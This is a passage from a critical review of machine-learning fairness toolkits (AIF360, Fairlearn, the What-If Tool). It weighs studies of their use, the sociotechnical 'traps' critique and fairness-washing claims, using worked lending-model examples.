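The lifetimes are weaker evidence than the counts. According to the commit dates in the paper, 19 of the 20 projects lasted less than 620 days from first commit to last, and half lasted 70 days or less. A line of code can't last longer than its project, so the median lifetime probably reflects either KServe, whose history covers six years, or dates pooled across projects. Developers also have little reason to revisit a metric in a project that lasts ten weeks.

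The search also missed functions that developers had renamed when importing them, and it covered only public code. If a bank used Fairlearn on its lending model, the study would almost certainly not include it. The results therefore can't show how often companies use toolkits, or whether companies mitigate bias more than these small public projects do.

Cannavale and colleagues analysed the messages developers attached to 128 commits that added, removed or altered fairness code. Many only described a model update or a file upload, and few explained why the developer had chosen a particular metric or threshold. Someone who inherits such a project can see that it calculates a fairness metric but can't tell whether anyone thought it was the right one.

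### Which problems could better software fix?

In the repository data, 32 of the 40 AIF360 calls across the 20 projects used the newer functions that follow scikit-learn's conventions, which suggests that a toolkit's design affects its use. The sample is small, but the result fits Lee and Singh's finding that practitioners struggle to add toolkits to existing systems.

*Fairkit-learn*, by Johnson, Bartola and colleagues, gives more direct evidence from a user study in which 54 students trained models with AIF360, scikit-learn and the researchers' own toolkit, fairkit-learn. Fairkit-learn tests many models and shows those that no other tested model beats on both fairness and accuracy. Students who used it produced models with a better balance of fairness and quality than students who used AIF360 or scikit-learn.

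This suggests that a toolkit can help people by organising the comparison rather than by adding metrics. But Johnson and colleagues built the toolkit they were testing, and their participants were students. Their most striking figures, models up to 67% fairer and 10% more accurate, are best cases from the comparison with scikit-learn, which is not a fairness toolkit, so they are little help in judging the advantage over AIF360. Even with a good display of trade-offs, users must still decide which kind of fairness to trade against accuracy, and most of Deng and colleagues' participants gave little thought to the consequences when making that choice.

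Some toolkits have changed since the early studies. *Aequitas Flow* (2024) cites Lee and Singh on the gaps in existing tools and extends Aequitas from a bias-auditing program into a framework for running whole experiments. Fairlearn has changed since Deng and colleagues' sessions, so some of the difficulties they saw may be gone. The What-If Tool has not, so criticisms of it from 2021 probably still hold.

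Fairness through unawareness is mainly a training problem, since practitioners can hold the idea before they open a toolkit. Software could still catch some cases, for example by warning a user who deletes a protected attribute without keeping a copy for testing. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* reports that participants in an earlier study asked for better educational resources inside the toolkits.

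Deng and colleagues report that practitioners also faced limited time and organisational constraints. A clearer manual won't help a team that has no record of applicants' race, or one that has only an afternoon to check a model before launch. A practitioner in that position may copy the example code despite knowing that it deserves more thought. Managers can change those conditions. Cannavale and colleagues cite research by Voria and others, who found that managers' involvement is a key factor in whether practitioners adopt fairness toolkits.

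## Do toolkits reduce fairness to a technical check and give false assurance?

The bank could avoid the mistakes described so far by keeping the group column for testing, thinking carefully about which metric suits a loan, and correcting the gap it finds. Critics say it could still be treating people unfairly, because the toolkit examines only data and decisions. They argue that toolkits encourage technical solutionism, the assumption that technical means alone can solve a social problem.

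Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that fairness is a property of whole social systems, such as employment or criminal justice, so calling a piece of software fair is a category error. They describe five "traps" that people fall into when they overlook this. They criticize research on fair machine learning in general, but all five traps apply to toolkits.

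### The five traps

People fall into the framing trap when they test only part of the system that is supposed to be fair. In Selbst and colleagues' example, a judge receives a defendant's risk score as a recommendation. The score's developer may guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some limit, but the guarantee fails if the judge overrides the score more often for one group.

The same could happen at the bank. Suppose the What-If Tool finds thresholds at which the model recommends 350 applicants from each group, a disparate impact ratio of 1. Loan officers then refuse 70 of the recommended applicants in B and approve 50 extra applicants in A. The final ratio is 280/400 = 0.7, which is outside AIF360's range. AIF360 and Fairlearn could both detect this, but only if someone thought to enter the officers' decisions in place of the model's. The worry is realistic, because when Green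 and Chen asked people to rule on defendants after seeing an algorithm's risk assessment, the participants tended to rate Black defendants as riskier than the algorithm had, and white defendants as less risky.

The portability trap is reusing a solution in a setting it doesn't suit. Programmers value reusable code, and Selbst and colleagues single out a method for putting a "fair wrapper" around any classifier. Fairlearn's reductions method also wraps around any suitable model, and AIF360 applies a threshold from hiring law to lending and criminal justice. Selbst and colleagues point out that even two courts may have different fairness concerns. But they underplay a benefit of portability, which is that a small lender can use fairness tests it could never afford to build itself.

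The formalism trap is treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. In US law, an employer who fires someone because of race acts illegally, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal. A metric that compares outcomes can't distinguish the two cases, because the outcome is the same. Procedure also matters in lending. If a bank refuses an applicant because her income record is wrong, she needs to learn the reason and have the record corrected. The bank could pass every group metric without offering any appeal.

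The ripple effect trap is ignoring how a new system changes the people around it. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of Fairlearn's user guide, gives the example of loan officers who used to discuss an applicant's situation with the applicant and with colleagues, but may stop once they have a score. Selbst and colleagues add that measurement can shift an institution's values towards whatever it measures. A bank that reviews selection rates every month may pay less attention to how its staff speak to customers.

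The last is the solutionism trap, which is the failure to consider that the best answer may not involve technology. Bellamy and colleagues want AIF360's users to get "from raw data to a fair model as easily as possible", a process that always ends in a model. If people in B default because a local employer has closed, longer repayment periods might help them more than reweighing. The bank can still reach that conclusion while using a toolkit, and a bad enough result might prompt it to.

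Selbst and colleagues use examples to argue what can go wrong, but they don't show how often toolkit users fall into the traps. They recommend that whatever a developer tests for fairness include at least one social element, such as the person who acts on the score, but they don't reject mathematics.

### Problems that a good score can hide

The bank's repayment records could be unfair. Suppose the bank used to charge people in B higher interest, and the model learned from those loans. Of the people in B marked in the records as likely defaulters, 100 would have repaid on A's terms, and the model refuses them all. The toolkit reports a true positive rate of 160/200 = 0.8 for B, equal to A's. If those 100 people were counted as people who would repay, the rate would be 160/300, or about 0.53. Every metric that relies on the recorded outcome has this weakness. Arrest records are a well-known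 example, because a group that the police watch more closely will have more arrests for the same amount of crime.

Checking one attribute at a time can also miss disparities between subgroups. For example, A and B might be the same size, each with equal numbers of men and women. If the bank approves 30% of men and 70% of women in A, and 70% of men and 30% of women in B, the selection rate is 50% for A, for B, for men and for women. Fairlearn lets users combine attributes, which would reveal the disparity. But five attributes with three values each produce 243 subgroups, and the bank's 2,000 applicants would average about eight per subgroup, too few for a reliable rate.

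Dividing the data into smaller groups can also reverse a disparity. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants overall, yet women had the higher acceptance rate in most of the departments examined. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Both calculations are correct, and users have to decide which one answers their question because no toolkit can determine that for them.

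A system can also score well on a fairness metric and still serve a harmful purpose. A lender that charged ruinous interest could approve groups A and B at the same rate and score 0, the ideal value, on statistical parity difference, while driving both groups into debt.

### How toolkits picture ethical work

Toolkits might still guide users towards these wider questions through their documentation. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) examined how 27 AI ethics toolkits describe the work of ethics and who should do it. They chose the 27 for variety and signs of real use from 57 candidates found in research papers and web searches in 2021. The set includes AIF360, Fairlearn and the What-If Tool, along with checklists, card decks and workshop guides. Technology companies were involved in making 16 of the 27.

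Most of the toolkits present ethics as technical work for individual developers and data scientists. Many urge users to involve the people a system affects, but they give little advice on how to find those people or what power to give them. They also give little help with conflict at work, and only one of the 27 offers resources for employees who want to organise and push their employer to change.

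The documentation is often inconsistent about whether technical tools alone can achieve fairness. Wong and colleagues list AIF360 and the What-If Tool both among the toolkits that suggest they can and among those that acknowledge they can't. For example, the What-If Tool's documentation leaves the definition of fairness to "humans, not computers", then presents the tool as the way to work out that definition.

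The study covers what toolkits' creators wrote, so it can't show how users interpreted that material. The sample was not meant to be representative, and some of it is now out of date. Wong and colleagues report in a footnote that Fairlearn had since added an explanation of the five traps to its guide.

### Thirty practitioners, with and without a toolkit

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, tested whether toolkits narrow their users' thinking. They interviewed 30 practitioners between April and June 2022. Eleven had used Fairlearn, nine had used AIF360, and ten had no practical experience of algorithmic fairness. Everyone worked through a task for a hospital that wanted to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Five of the newcomers then had a tutorial on Fairlearn and five on AIF360, and all ten did a second task about predicting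 people's use of medical services.

Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not naturally think about fairness. Afterwards they discussed unfair outputs, weighed metrics against each other and against accuracy, and considered mitigation. One said the toolkit had made them realise "there's bias everywhere". This is evidence in the toolkits' favour, but no comparison group did both tasks without a tutorial. The interviewers also asked about harms throughout, and one newcomer credited the conversation more than the software.

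Balayn and colleagues saw no sign that toolkits had either a good or a bad effect on people's attention to harms that fairness metrics don't cover, such as a harmful purpose or intrusive data collection. That counts against the strongest version of the critics' claim, that toolkits make people forget wider harms, but it also means that the toolkits did not bring those harms to mind. With only 30 interviews, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

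The evidence for false assurance is more direct. Some participants ran every available metric without considering what each one meant, or declared a model satisfactory once a few arbitrarily chosen values looked good.

| Experience with fairness | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 6 of 10 |
| Relatively more experienced | 4 of 9 |
| Very experienced | 2 of 11 |

The trend is plausible, but the groups are tiny. Even if experience made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the top and bottom rows would appear by chance about one time in 12. The sample may also make toolkit users in general look better than they are. Balayn and colleagues recruited partly through the toolkits' own chat channels, where keen users gather, and did not pay participants, so people interested in the subject were more likely to volunteer.

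More than half of the experienced participants had their own worries about toolkits. One said that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox". Another thought toolkits' greatest benefit was making practitioners realise how difficult fairness is. Participants' views of harm did not differ notably between Fairlearn and AIF360, which suggests that the choice of toolkit matters less than who uses it. All ten participants who had learned about fairness through contact with researchers or interdisciplinary teams judged metrics by the case at hand. Half of those who had learned mainly through code looked at every metric without reflecting on its meaning.

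### Feeling informed and being informed

A toolkit could give false assurance just by looking familiar. For *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built FairAware, a dashboard for a system that suggests job vacancies. The dashboard shows four fairness metrics and combines them into one overall score. The researchers tried it on 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers, using invented data on 10,000 candidates. Participants rated their own understanding and took a test of it.

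People who were more familiar with fairness metrics tended to feel they understood the tool better (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship). Familiarity had a correlation of only 0.20 with test scores, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). The median test score was 39.6% before people used the dashboard and 43.2% afterwards. Even so, 42 of the 70 people correctly named the most disadvantaged group for an attribute they had chosen. Those who spent longer on the task were more likely to get this right, but test scores did not predict success.

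Verheyden and colleagues conclude that people can spot a bias without understanding the metrics that reveal it, and that apparent experts may be the most overconfident. The first conclusion is better supported. A correlation of 0.20 among 70 people could reflect anything from no relationship to a moderate one of about 0.4, so the study can't show that familiarity is useless. The test is also an awkward measure of expertise. Questions on FairAware's own overall score accounted for 72% of the marks, and questions explicitly about metric definitions for 16%. Someone who knew disparate impact well could have lost marks for misunderstanding the dashboard.

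FairAware is not one of the three toolkits, and its users were not practitioners. The closest parallel is probably a manager who looks at a What-If Tool chart and feels ready to approve the model.

### Three claims about fairness washing

Fairness washing means using fairness measurements or tools to make a system or company appear fairer than it is. Critics use the term for three things, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

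**Sincere users gain false confidence.** This claim has the best support. Balayn and colleagues observed this with Fairlearn and AIF360, and one participant expressed "faith" in any toolkit that implemented its techniques correctly. The FairAware results also suggest this. No study has measured how common the problem is at work or traced a harmful decision to it.

**Organisations may report only the metrics that make them look good.** The bank could publish its first model's perfect scores for equal opportunity and precision and leave out the disparate impact ratio. AIF360 makes this easier because it offers so many metrics that some will usually look good. But studies of the three toolkits document no company doing this with them, so for now the claim rests on argument. In the nearest precedent, Northpointe defended COMPAS using the metric that the score satisfied, but it was replying to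 a public accusation and the case involved none of the toolkits. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that selective reporting is rare, since a company that leaves out a bad result has no reason to mention it.

One participant in Balayn and colleagues' study thought that a company would have trouble admitting publicly that it had altered its model's decisions to make them fairer. Companies may therefore have reasons to hide sincere attempts at fairness as well as failures.

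**Companies may gain a good reputation by releasing toolkits.** IBM Research invited people to use AIF360 "to help engender trust in AI", so trust was a stated aim of the release. Seeking trust doesn't imply deception, and nobody has shown that IBM, Microsoft or Google gained reputation from their toolkits or used them to avoid harder changes. Later events don't settle the companies' motives. IBM and Microsoft reduced their control by handing their projects over. Google's neglect of the What-If Tool might mean that publicity had been the goal, or only that its developers had moved to other work.

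### Do the developers' warnings work?

AIF360's developers concede much of this criticism. Bellamy and colleagues write that its metrics and algorithms "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations". The metrics concern who receives which benefits, and the paper leaves compensation for past harm to future work. Usage guidance reproduced in Edwin Wenink's notes on AI Fairness 360 restricts the toolkit to "a very limited setting", namely allocation or risk assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes. This setting includes a bank's lending model but excludes many of the systems that practitioners might want to check.

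Fairlearn's maintainers go further in their guide, which teaches all five traps, avoids the word "debiasing", and warns that sometimes no metric may be suitable. Fairlearn's *How to talk and write about fairness in AI* asks contributors to repeat the maintainers' warning about the limits of software.

Warnings about toolkits' limits often appear beside more appealing claims. In a white paper on Fairlearn written with the consultancy EY, Microsoft (2020) reports that mitigation cut a disparity at a financial services company from 8 percentage points to 1, with no statistically significant effect on the company's costs. In the next paragraph, it warns that no toolkit will "solve" fairness, but a busy manager will probably remember the reported improvement instead.

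Another reply is that open code lets outsiders check a company's claims. Anyone can read how AIF360 calculates a metric, and the toolkit can load the COMPAS records that ProPublica published, so a student can check the competing claims about COMPAS. But ProPublica's journalists could investigate COMPAS because they had the defendants' scores and later records. A rejected loan applicant can read Fairlearn's source code but has neither the bank's model nor its data.

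There is little evidence on whether warnings change behaviour, and it is discouraging. Balayn and colleagues observe that practitioners do not always seem to consider Fairlearn's existing warnings. In the FairAware study, the 28 people who named the explanations page among the tool's most helpful parts averaged 45.0% on the test, compared with 45.3% for everyone else. They may differ from the rest in other ways, so this doesn't prove that explanations are useless.

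Both research teams suggest interrupting the user. Balayn and colleagues propose pop-up warnings and attention checks, while Verheyden and colleagues propose short quiz questions, such as asking which way the overall score would move if one metric got worse. Neither team tested its proposal, and Balayn and colleagues acknowledge that the additions could become new boxes to tick. Researchers could partly test whether interruptions help by giving practitioners the same toolkit with and without them, then counting how many practitioners question the metric, the data or the need for a model.
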